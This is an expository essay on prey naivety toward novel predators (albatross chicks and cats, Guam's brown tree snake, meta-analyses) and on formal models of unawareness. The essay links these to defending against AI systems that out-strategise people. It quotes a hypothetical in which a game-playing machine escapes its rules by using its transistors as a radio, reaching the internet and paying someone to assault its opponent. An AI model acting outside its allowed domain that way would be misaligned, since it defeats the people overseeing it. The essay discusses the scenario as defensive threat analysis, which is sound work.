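# Defending against adversaries whose strategies lie outside the defender's concepts

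## What it means for a strategy to lie outside the defender's concepts

Wandering albatrosses nest on the ground in the Kerguelen archipelago, a group of French islands in the southern Indian Ocean. A chick hatches in March and fledges in November, and for most of that time it sits alone on its nest while its parents feed at sea, sometimes for weeks. Southern giant petrels and feral cats come to the nest and occasionally attack. The petrel, a large seabird that both scavenges and hunts, evolved alongside the albatross. The cats descend from animals that people brought to the islands in the 1950s, and researchers first documented cats killing albatross chicks there in 2014.

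Cotton, Barbraud and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological and behavioural responses of wandering albatross chicks*, photographed nests every two minutes and examined the pictures in which a chick was looking at a predator in front of it. Chicks reared up, neck raised and bill clapping, in 36% of encounters with petrels and 16% of encounters with cats. The stress hormone corticosterone also rose faster during handling in chicks with more petrels around their nests, while the number of cats made no detectable difference. Yet in that colony and season, cats killed eight chicks and petrels killed two. The samples are small (38 nests for the behaviour, fewer for the blood), and petrels are much taller than cats, which could explain some of the difference in response. Still, it makes sense that chicks would not learn to fear cats. A chick that a cat attacks usually dies, its parents are rarely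 there to raise an alarm, and probably only a few cats ever attack chicks, so most of the cats a chick sees do it no harm.

A defender chooses its response by classifying what it meets, so it does not defend itself against an attack that fits none of its classes or that it classes as harmless. Biologists have studied this problem mostly in prey. They call a predator novel when the prey population has neither evolved with it nor encountered it in living experience. They call the prey's resulting failure to respond effectively naivety, and distinguish four levels of it. The same problem arises between people, and it may arise between people and AI systems that are better strategists than they are.

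Prey judge danger from cues, which are anything they can sense that carries information about danger or safety, such as a scent, a shape or a neighbour's behaviour. Recognition is telling a threat's cues apart from harmless ones. A targeted response requires recognition, but recognition does not guarantee a good response. For example, a flightless chick on an open nest could recognise a cat and still be unable to fly away.

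For an animal, then, a concept in the sense needed here is a way of sorting cues that leads to a response. The albatross chick has one that covers giant petrels, whatever mixture of size, shape and movement sets it off, and nobody has to suppose that the chick carries a picture of a petrel in its head. Cats mostly fall outside it. (Not entirely, since 16% is not zero.)

A person's concepts also sort cues, but people can combine their concepts, use them to reason about things they have never encountered, and learn a new one from a sentence. Their concepts still have gaps. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) gives the example of someone who wonders whether Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by switching alone, but who has never come across the broader notion of a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium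 is a correlated equilibrium, so the possibility this person is considering entails something they cannot yet think about.

### Three ways to be surprised

The mildest kind of surprise comes from an opponent whose options the defender knows in full. For example, suppose a chess novice plays Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. If Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, the novice can list them all and give each a probability of 5%. The entry *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a character much cleverer than himself, adds a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the novice's own probabilities. The novice's forecast of the next move is then the same for both opponents, but the novice still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An odd move by RandomBlue is good news for the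 novice, while an odd move by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something better than the best move the novice could see.

In other cases the defender never thinks of the option, but would see why it matters if someone briefly mentioned it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use the example of a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wants it. He has not thought of the regulations at all, which is different from thinking them unlikely. He does have the concepts he needs, since he knows what a regulation is. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish this failure to attend to something from lacking the concepts to conceive of it. Their example of inattention is the police inspector in the Sherlock Holmes story,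 who overlooks the fact that the dog did nothing in the night but understands at once when Holmes points it out. A missing concept takes longer to supply, but if a short explanation supplies it, the defender can then understand the option, just as the inspector understood Holmes.

Sometimes showing the defender the strategy does not help. Suppose someone in the tenth century wants to cool a house. They might think of running river water through the rooms, or would at least understand the idea if shown it. A drawing of an air conditioner would not help them, because they don't know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

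The air conditioner example comes from *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a short text by a writer on the risks of advanced AI, where it is set in the eleventh century. *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable, relative to an observer, when the observer cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind. The agent is strongly cognitively uncontainable when it can win using facts the observer lacks, so that the observer would not recognise the strategy as a winning one even on seeing it in advance. The unforeseen regulation illustrates an omitted option, and the air conditioner illustrates the strong form.

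Both differ from the unpredictability of a better chess player, though Yudkowsky's own usage distinguishes them less sharply. He counts a strong chess program as uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might do. The novice cannot imagine all its plans, but each plan is a series of legal moves, and a novice who sees it played out can check that it ends in checkmate. The novice lacks calculation, which more time or a faster computer would supply. An agent also doesn't have to be cleverer than the observer to be uncontainable. The cats of Kerguelen do not succeed by outthinking anyone, and Yudkowsky allows for a program that is less competent than people overall but searches a region of possibilities that people handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description.

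Uncontainability also depends on the domain. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a person who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so even the most intelligent opponent can only draw. This guarantee holds only within the rules of the game. A machine playing in a real room could in principle act outside them, and Yudkowsky imagines one that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent. The domain can also work in the observer's favour, since a novice who cannot follow a chess program's moves still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

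The companion entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich to the extent that its strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for an observer to find all the best ones, and that its known workings don't let the observer rule outcomes out. The second condition matters more to a defender, because it is sometimes possible to limit the outcomes without listing the strategies. Chemists, for example, understand reactions well enough to be confident that no mixture of non-radioactive reagents turns lead into gold, without considering every recipe. Human psychology offers few limits of that kind. *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, the online reference work that first published these definitions, lists human psychology as a rich domain and raises the question of how well people in the tenth century could have set an upper limit on the technology of the twentieth.

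### Being unsure and being unaware

A small game shows how a missing option hurts the defender. The defender knows of two attacks, A and B, and can guard against only one. The defender loses nothing if it guards against the attack that comes, and loses 10 if it guards against the wrong one. The attacker also has a third attack, C, which has no column in the defender's payoff table.

| Defender's loss | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
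|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Guard against B | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A defender who thinks A and B equally likely expects to lose 5 with either guard, and any evidence that shifts the odds helps her choose. Ordinary decision theory handles this kind of uncertainty well. But if the attacker always plays C, she loses 10 every time, however carefully she weighs A against B. Her payoff table lacks both a column for C and a row for a guard against it, so she won't consider such a guard even if one would be easy to put in place.

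Adding an entry for "something else", with probability r, doesn't help the defender choose between guarding against A and guarding against B. Her expected loss is 5(1 − r) + rx if she guards against A and 5(1 − r) + ry if she guards against B, where x and y are her losses from the unknown attack in each case. Since she has no description of that attack, she has no reason to set x above or below y, so she treats them as equal and the new terms drop out of the comparison. The two options compare as they did before, whether she sets r at 1% or 90%.

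The probability r can affect her choice if she has a response that does not depend on which attack comes. Suppose she can withdraw behind a wall, with a loss of 6. If she assumes that the unknown attack would cause a loss of 10 in the open and no extra loss behind the wall, then either guard has an expected loss of 5 + 5r, and withdrawing is better once r exceeds one fifth. But this comparison requires her to assign losses to an attack that she cannot describe. By keeping the loss from withdrawal at 6, she assumes that the attack cannot get past the wall, which is a substantial claim about it.

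A defender who gives C a probability of zero has considered C and dismissed it, presumably for a reason, and somebody could argue her out of it. Many formal accounts distinguish this from unawareness with a symmetry condition, which Holliday accepts: a person is unaware of an event exactly when she is unaware of its not happening. Someone who gives C zero probability is certain that C will not happen, so she is aware of C. Unawareness of one thing can also sustain false confidence about another. Holliday describes an investor who is confident that a firm is profitable, when in fact the firm is committing fraud to look profitable. The investor has the idea of profitability in mind but is wrong about it. He may be unaware of a sophisticated type of fraud, and if somebody described it to him, he might realise that none of his checks had ruled it out.

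### Why unawareness is hard to model

Economists describe what an agent knows with a state space, a list Ω of all the ways the world might be. In each state the agent considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it holds in all of them. She is uncertain when she considers several states possible and cannot tell which is the real one. Dekel and colleagues showed that this model cannot represent unawareness.

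They asked for three things that seem hard to refuse. Someone unaware of an event E does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. She never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it. (She may well know that there is something she is unaware of, which is the position of the defender who writes down "something else".) And if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. Write K for knowing, U for being unaware and ¬ for "not". The three requirements then give

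U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω).

Suppose an agent is unaware of E. The model requires that nobody knows they are unaware of a particular thing, so the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state. In this kind of model, a statement true in every state is a tautology, equivalent to "it is raining or it is not". But an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of her own unawareness, so she does not know that this statement is true. There is therefore a tautology she does not know. The usual state-space model has agents know all tautologies, so she cannot have been unaware of E in the first place. If a modeller drops that rule and keeps only the rule that an agent who knows something also knows whatever follows from it, she knows nothing at all, because tautologies follow from everything. Dekel and colleagues then tried a weaker condition, that anyone aware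 of a matter can recognise an obvious tautology about it. Under that condition, an agent unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They traced the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's. If the agent has never thought of C, her descriptions should leave C out, but they cannot do so when she and the analyst share a single list.

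*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2006) replaces the single list of states with many lists, called spaces, ordered by the richness of their vocabulary. Every state in a richer space has a counterpart in each poorer one that describes the same situation in less detail. The real state may belong to a rich space while every state the agent considers possible belongs to a poorer one, where certain events are neither true nor false because that space has no words for them. In the small game, the analyst's space mentions A, B and C, while every state the defender considers possible lies in a space that mentions only A and B. The three requirements still hold, and she can know a good deal about A and B.

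Some researchers dispute that the single list had to go. Fritz and Lederman object that the 1998 proof imposes its requirements on every state in the model, including states included only to represent what the agent has in mind. They give a three-state example of the standard kind in which the requirements hold at the state that matters and the agent is unaware of something without being unaware of everything. Holliday keeps the single list but fills it with partial descriptions, and avoids the result by slightly weakening one requirement. These researchers disagree about how to formalize unawareness, but none of them doubts that people are often unaware of things.

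Heifetz and colleagues model several agents at once, and in their main example each side has overlooked something. A firm is worth 100, but a possible lawsuit would lower its value by 10 and a possible innovation would raise it by 10. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, so he thinks the firm is worth 90 or 100. The buyer has thought only of the innovation, so she thinks it is worth 100 or 110. She offers 100 and he accepts. Both expect to gain, and each can explain the other's willingness to trade by supposing that the other has overlooked something. Each is right about this, but neither can tell, from the possibilities they can describe, that they have overlooked something too.

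## How naive prey fail, and how often

In 2007 Peter Banks and Chris Dickman proposed three levels of prey naivety, and *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions* (Carthey and Banks, 2014) added a fourth. Biologists had previously treated prey as either recognising an introduced predator or not. The levels follow the order of events in an attack. Prey have to recognise the predator, respond in a way that suits it, and respond well enough to escape, without giving up so much food or time that the defence does more harm than good.

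### The four levels

At level 1 the prey do not recognise the predator, so they do nothing. The albatross chicks that mostly ignored cats come close to this. Bandicoots, small Australian marsupials, are another case. According to *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, they are naive towards dogs on an island but not on the mainland, where their ancestors lived alongside dingoes.

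It is hard to prove that an animal has failed to recognise something. In 1998 Banks reported that wild Australian bush rats entered traps smelling of fox as readily as clean traps, which suggested that they did not connect the smell with danger. A review of research on predator odours, *Are single odorous components of a predator sufficient to elicit defensive behaviors*, notes that a startled rat may bolt into a trap and that animals often approach a smell to investigate it, so a rat in a trap did not necessarily feel safe.

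At level 2 the prey recognise the predator but respond in a way that does not suit it. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) gives the example of freezing when the predator hunts by scent. *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010) describes, from unpublished data, a more harmful response by the New Zealand mudsnail, which has spread to North America. When the snails detect the chemical traces of crayfish, they hide under rocks or burrow into the bed. This protects them from fish, but crayfish often live under rocks too, so they eat large numbers of the snails.

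At level 3, the prey's response is reasonable, but the predator defeats it. Water voles in Europe have an innate fear of the American mink and run to their burrows when they detect one, but a female mink is small enough to follow them in. Sih and colleagues list the voles alongside the mudsnails as a case of inappropriate response, but level 3 seems a better fit, since a burrow does keep out larger predators. The boundary between the two levels depends on how broadly one describes the response. The voles' response is appropriate if described as taking cover, but inappropriate if described as entering a hole wide enough for a female mink.

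Level 4 is overreaction. The prey survive the predator but hide for longer than the danger warrants and lose feeding time. Carthey and Blumstein expect this mainly where the new predator belongs to a familiar archetype, a set of predators that the same defences work against. The prey can then defend themselves, and the remaining danger is overusing those defences.

Wooster, Ramp and colleagues (2024), in *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, looked for overreaction in the field. They set out trays of sand mixed with peanut fragments in the deserts of Australia, where small mammals have lived with foxes for about a century, and in Israel and California, where foxes are native. After two days of baseline filming, they placed a dropping from either a fox or a local herbivore beside each tray. Fox droppings made small mammals more vigilant, by similar amounts inside and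 outside the foxes' native range. The Australian animals also spent less time at fox-scented trays, while the Israeli and American ones spent more. But the Australian animals took as many peanuts as before, so Wooster and colleagues found no sign that the extra caution reduced how much food they got. This evidence is fairly weak, since fox scent did not reduce the number of peanuts taken on any continent. The animals often carried peanuts away to eat or store elsewhere, so the number missing may have been a poor measure of fear.

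Knowing the level helps predict what will happen to the prey. Carthey and Blumstein consider eleven combinations of evolutionary and living experience. In four of them, the prey cannot tell the predator's cues from harmless ones, and Carthey and Blumstein predict a very poor outcome, probably a decline to extinction. In the other seven, the prey can tell the difference, but some still face a poor outcome because they may respond at level 2 or 3. Carthey and Blumstein say these predictions still need formal testing. The level also affects what would help the prey. For example, water voles already recognise mink, so training them to do so would be pointless.

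Some prey, like the albatross chick on its open nest, also have bodies and habits that leave them vulnerable in ways that responding differently to predators could not quickly fix. The kakapo, a parrot that evolved in New Zealand without mammalian predators, cannot fly, nests on the ground and makes mating calls that are easy to locate. Carthey and Blumstein put its population at 126.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

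The brown tree snake reached Guam, an island in the western Pacific, by accident around 1950. It hunts at night, mostly in trees, and few people noticed it or what it was doing as it spread across the island over the next two decades. People eventually noticed that the forest birds were disappearing. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* tells how the biologist Julie Savidge set out to find the disease responsible. She searched the forests and the birds with the help of pathologists and pesticide specialists, found no sign of one, and concluded that the snake was to blame.

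According to *Impacts of Alien Reptiles and Amphibians*, the snake eliminated ten species of forest bird, three of seabird, six of lizard and one to three of bat from Guam within about forty years. The island had only twelve species of forest bird to begin with, and the other two became very rare. By the late 1990s, the Micronesian starling survived mainly as a group of about 50 birds in an urban area, and fewer than 20 Mariana crows remained, with one known pair. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems*, report that by 1990 most of the island's forest held just three native vertebrate species, all small lizards.

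Fritts and Rodda found some support for the obvious explanation, naivety, but they also point to the snake's exceptional abilities as a predator, weaknesses in the island's ecosystem, and the supply of other prey. Guam's introduced prey animals, whose ancestors had evolved with such predators, kept up their numbers and fed the snakes while the snakes ate the native species to extinction.

Little direct evidence exists of how Guam's birds behaved when they first met the snake. *Impacts of Alien Reptiles and Amphibians* explains that this is common because a novel predator may leave only a short period to observe the decline. Usually people notice that a species has become rare and then work back to a predator that arrived at about the right time. Traits unrelated to recognizing the snake also affected how long each bird species lasted. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003) found that species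 with large clutches and large bodies persisted longer, though large size seems only to have delayed their disappearance. Guam therefore shows how complete a collapse can be, but not how much of it was due to naivety.

### Deaths and the costs of fear

Predators harm prey by killing them and by frightening them. An animal that spends the day hiding eats less, grows less and raises fewer young. Sih and colleagues call the deaths consumptive effects and the harm from fear non-consumptive effects. They cite an earlier meta-analysis suggesting that non-consumptive effects can be as large as consumptive effects, or larger.

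Prey can reduce deaths by accepting more loss from fear, or the reverse. Suppose that e is the effort they put into defence, D(e) is their loss from deaths and F(e) is their loss from fear. More effort lowers D and raises F. Sih and colleagues assume that a little caution prevents many deaths with little loss from fear, while each further reduction in deaths adds more loss from fear than the last. The total loss, D(e) + F(e), is then lowest where F′(e) = −D′(e), the point at which a little more effort would add as much loss from fear as it prevented from deaths. Prey with a long history with a predator should end up near that point.

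Prey that do not recognise a predator put almost no effort into defence. Suppose a familiar predator kills 10 out of every 100 prey in a year, and hiding from it means the prey raise 10 fewer young. An unrecognised predator might kill 30, with no young lost to hiding. The prey's total loss is then half as large again, 30 instead of 20, but the predator gets three times as much food. Level 2 is potentially worse for the prey because they also bear the losses from hiding, as the mudsnails under the rocks do when they give up feeding time and are still killed.

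The shift towards deaths matters because a predator cannot live on fear. Prey that stay hidden may be hungry and raise few young, but the predator goes hungry too. When it eats them instead, it gains the energy to breed. The standard Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey shows the effect. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators. Let a be the rate at which each predator catches prey, b the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m the predators' death rate. The predator population then changes at the rate

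dP/dt = (baN − m)P.

The predator population grows whenever prey density N is greater than m/(ba). If naivety triples the catch rate a, this threshold falls by two-thirds, so the predators keep multiplying at prey densities that would once have starved them. Sih and colleagues note that in versions of the model with a time lag, a high catch rate can push predator numbers well above what the environment can support. The prey then crash, and the predators either crash after them or move on to new areas with naive prey. Least weasels and Chinese mitten crabs have gone through similar booms and busts, though the cause of the busts is unclear.

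On Guam the snakes also ate introduced prey. If there are N₂ of these prey and the snakes catch them at a rate a₂, the snake population grows whenever b(aN + a₂N₂) is greater than m. With enough introduced prey, this holds even when N is zero, so the native birds could disappear entirely without the snakes running short of food. This matches Fritts and Rodda's account.

Novelty can also harm an introduced predator, because its prey and surroundings are new to it. It could hunt badly, or fall victim to local predators that it fails to recognise. Many introduced predators never establish themselves. Sih and colleagues suggest that the notorious invaders may be the relatively rare cases in which novelty helped the predator. They think this is most likely where the invaded community resembles the predator's home but has no predator of the same kind. The predator then already knows how to deal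 with the prey, which have no experience of anything like it.

Mistakes also tend to harm prey more than predators. A fox that investigates a strange smell and finds nothing to eat loses very little, but a bandicoot that investigates a fox may be killed. In *Deadly intentions*, Bytheway, Price and Banks (2016) presented the smell of bandicoots to wild foxes at an Australian site where the foxes had no experience of bandicoots. The foxes took more interest in it than in the smell of black rats, a prey they had evolved with.

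### Do introduced predators do more damage?

Biologists have used meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies on a common scale, to find out how often naive prey fail. Some meta-analyses measure the damage predators do to prey populations, and others measure how prey behave when they detect a predator.

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that introduced predators do more damage to prey than native ones. Salo, Korpimäki and colleagues (2007), in *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations*, pooled 45 replicated and 35 unreplicated field experiments in which researchers had changed the numbers of predatory mammals or birds and recorded what happened to vertebrate prey. Introduced predators had twice the impact of native ones. The difference came mainly from mainland Australia, where introduced predators had a far greater impact than elsewhere.

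Paolucci, MacIsaac and Ricciardi (2013) note in *Origin matters* that Australia supplied half of Salo and colleagues' data. Their own meta-analysis covered the whole world, included herbivores and invertebrates, and drew 73 effects from 62 studies. They measured each effect as the natural logarithm of prey abundance with the consumer present divided by abundance without it. On this scale, introduced consumers had 2.4 times the effect of native ones. On continents, the averages were −0.895 for introduced consumers and −0.315 for native ones, which correspond to prey populations about 59% and 27% smaller. Paolucci and colleagues were surprised that islands did not fare significantly worse than continents. When they excluded field surveys, leaving only experiments, the difference between introduced and native consumers was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). Only three of the studies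 compared both kinds of consumer in the same place, so most of the comparison is between different ecosystems.

An introduced predator can also have about the same effect on prey as a native one. For *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, Smith, Dickman and Banks (2017) removed black rats from four woodland sites around Sydney and left them at four others. They caught about half as many garden skinks per day where the rats remained, although with only eight sites the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The effect size was 0.92. Salo and colleagues had found a typical range of 0.40 to 0.91 for native predators and 1.22 to 3.05 for introduced ones, so the black rats had roughly the effect of a strong native predator. Smith and colleagues suggest that the skinks cope because they evolved alongside native Australian rats. In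 New Zealand, where reptiles evolved without mammalian predators, a skink of similar size became thirty times more numerous after rat control.

Naivety could explain why introduced predators do more damage on average, and Paolucci and colleagues think it does. But these experiments counted prey without recording how they responded, and a hungrier predator would produce the same pattern even if every prey animal recognised it. Faria (2025) found support for this alternative in another meta-analysis, in which non-native consumers tended to have higher maximum feeding rates than native ones. The difference was largest for molluscs and herbivores and tended to be greater in fresh water, so feeding rate may explain less about foxes and cats. Even so, researchers can't show that prey are naive from heavier losses alone and have to observe how the prey behave.

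### Do prey respond to introduced predators?

Australia has the world's worst record of mammal extinctions and declines, largely because of cats and foxes that people introduced about 150 years ago. *Australian native mammals recognise and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) analysed 94 responses of Australian mammals to predator cues. The mammals consistently treated foxes as a threat, possibly because they had lived with the dingo, which belongs to the same family, for thousands of years. This counts against Banks's own 1998 interpretation of the bush rats.

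The mammals also consistently responded to cats, but in four of the seven available studies they responded by taking risks. These animals noticed something but responded wrongly, which is closer to level 2 than level 1. Seven studies are too few to settle much, but Banks and colleagues reasonably concluded that a simple failure to recognise introduced predators does not explain Australia's losses. They called for more research on whether the responses are appropriate.

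Prey may be more naive in water than on land. *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020) drew on 40 studies from around the world and found that prey were naive towards introduced predators in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land. Naivety was strongest where the predator had no native relative in the same genus, and it declined with the number of generations since the predator arrived. *A global meta-analysis of the ecological impacts of alien species* gives similar evidence for amphibians, which reduced their activity in the presence of introduced species, but less than in the presence of harmful native ones. Freshwater prey have also suffered some of the worst losses. After people introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria in the 1950s, about 40% of the lake's native cichlid species disappeared within two decades. Biologists often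 blame the cichlids' naivety, though they have mostly assumed it rather than tested it.

The strongest challenge to the idea is *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022). It collects 26 studies, containing 134 experiments, on how small mammals respond to the scent of medium-sized predatory mammals. The experiments covered 36 prey species, six introduced predators and 12 native ones. They compared behaviour near predator scent with behaviour near a control scent, measured by, for example, how much food the animals left uneaten and how readily they entered traps.

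Wallach and colleagues put the results on a scale called Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average responses to predator scent and to the control, divided by the standard deviation. Prey scored 0.6 for both introduced and native predators, with no detectable difference (p = 0.81). If responses follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, a g of 0.6 means that the average animal near predator scent is warier than about 73% of animals near the control. Wariness also had no detectable relationship with how closely the introduced predator was related to a native one, how similar its way of life was, or how long it had been present. Larger prey were warier, whether the predator was native or not. Wallach and colleagues think this is because larger prey within this range of sizes run a higher risk, and that prey respond to a predator's danger rather than its origin.

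The equal scores are imprecise, each with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.9. If we treat the two estimates as independent, which is only approximately right, the true scores could differ by about 0.4 in either direction. The test of whether unusual predators provoke less wariness is weaker still, because it rests on only six introduced species. But the data don't show the large, lasting deficit we would expect if small mammals needed thousands of years to learn to fear a new predator.

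### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Separating land from water resolves part of the disagreement. Anton and colleagues found no overall naivety on land, and Wallach and colleagues studied only land mammals. The two groups agree on the main question for the animals both studied, but they disagree about whether a predator's relatives and the time since its arrival matter.

A more important reason is the choice of animals. Wallach and colleagues included only free-living prey that were born in places where the predator also lived, or had moved there by themselves. They excluded studies in laboratories and enclosures, captive-bred animals, and animals that people had moved from elsewhere. They wanted to test the claim that prey remain vulnerable to introduced predators despite generations of experience, and earlier meta-analyses had mixed experienced and inexperienced prey. Moseby (2015) distinguishes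 naivety that comes from a lifetime without predators, as in captive-bred animals, from naivety that comes from a lack of shared evolution. By excluding inexperienced animals, Wallach and colleagues could look for the second kind alone.

But a fox that prey have lived with for a century is no longer a novel predator, even though people still call it introduced. The animals in these experiments also descend from survivors. For example, a predator might arrive on an island with ten prey species, and four might fail to recognise it and die out within a decade. Biologists who tested the other six a century later might find them all suitably wary. They would be right that the living species are not naive, but wrong to conclude that naivety had never mattered, because it had already wiped out four species.

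Wallach and colleagues accept this. They consider short-term naivety towards unfamiliar predators well supported, and allow that it may have contributed to past extinctions. They conclude that "populations that survive first contact are typically savvy". Wooster and colleagues go slightly further and think that species that did not recognise foxes when foxes arrived in Australia probably went extinct. Three species of potoroo, a small relative of the kangaroo, disappeared from parts of New South Wales about ten years after foxes became established there, which left little time for a biologist to set up an experiment. Evidence from inexperienced animals also fits. Foxes were the main cause of death among captive bettongs, another small relative of the kangaroo, that conservationists released into the wild.

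None of this proves that naivety killed the potoroos. Wallach and colleagues point out that introduced predators may do damage because of local conditions, and Wooster and colleagues suggest habitat loss or the absence of larger predators as examples. The potoroos might have recognised foxes but had nowhere to hide. Studying the threatened species that survive could help to separate these explanations, but only one study of them met Wallach and colleagues' criteria. It found that bilbies, rabbit-sized marsupials, respond to the scent of cats about as strongly as other small mammals respond to predators.

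The experiments also don't show whether prey would survive an attack. A mammal that grows more vigilant near a fox dropping isn't at level 1, but it might still freeze when it should run, or run when the fox is faster. Banks and colleagues' results with cats give some reason to worry about this. Wallach and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as showing that Australian mammals are equally wary of native and introduced predators, which describes its results for foxes better than its results for cats. Wooster and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, where the animals encountered droppings but never a live fox. They also combined their field results with earlier ones, totaling 80 experiments on 27 prey species, and again found no significant difference between foxes' native and introduced ranges (p = 0.08). This check is only partly independent, because most of the data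 came from Wallach and colleagues' collection.

Lasting failure to recognise an introduced predator therefore seems uncommon among small land mammals. There is no comparable estimate for first contact. Calculating a rate would require a record of every time prey met a novel predator, including introductions that failed unnoticed and declines that nobody observed. Guiden (2019) concluded that biologists had no basis for predicting where and when novelty makes predation stronger or weaker. Wallach and colleagues (2022) wrote that their results could not be used to predict whether a future introduction would drive prey to extinction, and that any introduction, even the return of a native predator, is likely to raise prey deaths for a time. That may be long enough to wipe out a small prey population.

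## How prey tell a predator from something harmless

Prey sometimes recognise a predator that neither they nor their ancestors have met. In one experiment, black-tailed deer, which live in western North America, responded to models of a tiger and a puma, their natural predator, but not to models of a leopard or a harmless mule deer. *Learning to distinguish between predators and non-predators* (Mitchell, Chivers and colleagues, 2015) mentions one suggested explanation, that the leopard's spots disguised the shape of its body. The deer had no history with tigers or leopards, so their response probably depended on how much each model resembled a puma.

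### Recognising a predator without having met it

Cox and Lima, who introduced the idea of archetypes in 2006, expected prey to be naive towards predators of an unfamiliar archetype. As a practical shortcut, they suggested treating each family of predators, such as cats or dogs, as one archetype. Two predators belong to the same archetype if the same defences work against both, but prey cannot sense this and must rely on cues. A deer's defences against pumas would presumably help against a leopard too, but the deer won't use them if it doesn't respond to the leopard.

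Closely related predators share some scent cues, at least in Australia. *Novel predators emit novel cues* (Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues, 2017) examined whether Australia's introduced predators smell different from its native ones. The study analysed the chemicals that evaporated from about 200 samples of urine, droppings and bedding from dingoes, dogs, foxes, cats, Tasmanian devils and two species of quoll (a smaller marsupial predator). The marsupials differed from the other predators in all three kinds of sample, most clearly in urine. Only dogs and dingoes had similar profiles in all three, which could explain why prey that have long lived with dingoes also seem to recognise dogs. But the study did not test whether any prey animal could tell the samples apart.

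Prey might also use a label, a feature that many predators share because of how they live. In some environments, animals with large, forward-facing eyes are likely to be predators, and large, fast fish are more likely to be predatory than small, slow ones. Digested meat may leave a label in an animal's smell. The urine of several carnivores is rich in a chemical called 2-phenylethylamine, which is scarce or undetectable in the urine of many herbivores. Rats and mice avoid it without learning to. However, Carthey and colleagues found no data on this chemical in marsupials, and no single predator compound has frightened every prey species tested. In the team's own samples, no compound accounted for more than 2.6% of the difference between any two groups. The team thinks prey learn or evolve to recognise whole mixtures of chemicals, which would make it harder to recognise a predator with a new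 mixture.

A label can also alert prey to danger without showing them which defence to use. Some mayflies escape stoneflies, which hunt along stream beds, by swimming up into open water, but Sih and colleagues note that this puts them at greater risk from fish. A mayfly that detected only "predator" could easily choose the wrong defence.

When a predator disappears from an area, its prey may keep the ability to recognise it because other predators remain. This idea, the multipredator hypothesis, assumes defences against different predators are genetically linked. An animal that responds to only one of its predators can still be killed by another, so natural selection favours animals that inherit the responses together. Carthey and Blumstein give the example of tammar wallabies, small relatives of the kangaroo, on islands without mammalian predators. The wallabies kept the ability to respond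 to mammalian predators where they still lived with other kinds of predator, but rapidly lost it where they had no predators at all.

The ability to recognise a predator can also lie dormant until experience revives it. Carthey and Blumstein call this a recoverable template. Their example is the elk of Yellowstone National Park, which quickly resumed their defences after people reintroduced wolves. Losing a calf might revive the template in a mother elk.

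### The decision tree

Carthey and Blumstein combine these mechanisms in a decision tree. Its questions cover the prey's history with the predator, then with other predators. The answers lead to eleven scenarios, and the prey recognize the predator in seven of them.

| | Prey's history with this predator | What else matters | Mechanism | Can they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolved with it and still live with it | Nothing | Adaptation | Yes |
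| 2 | Evolved with it, but it has been absent | Other predators remained | Linked defences | Yes |
| 3 | Evolved with it, but it has been absent | No predators for a short time | Adaptation | Yes |
| 4 | Evolved with it, but it has been absent | No predators for a medium time | Recoverable template | Yes |
| 5 | Evolved with it, but it has been absent | No predators for a long time | Loss of unused defences | No |
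| 6 | None | Evolved with a similar archetype | Archetype | Yes |
| 7 | None | No similar archetype, but its cues include a label | Label | Yes |
| 8 | None | No similar archetype and no label | Naivety | No |
| 9 | None | Did not evolve with any predators | Naivety | No |
| 10 | Have lived with it since it arrived | Too little time to adjust | Naivety | No |
| 11 | Have lived with it since it arrived | Enough time to learn or evolve | Rapid change | Yes |

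When wolves returned to Yellowstone in 1995, after an absence of about seventy years, the elk there had never met one, although their ancestors had evolved with wolves. If the elk have experience of any other predator, the decision tree leads to scenario 2, and they should recognise wolves straight away. If they don't, the outcome depends on how long elk have lived without predators. Carthey and Blumstein use the elk to illustrate scenario 4, in which recognition returns after some experience. But bears and coyotes stayed in Yellowstone while the wolves were gone, so a strict reading of the tree would put the elk in scenario 2. The elk come to recognise wolves in both scenarios, but in scenario 4 they need a bad experience first.

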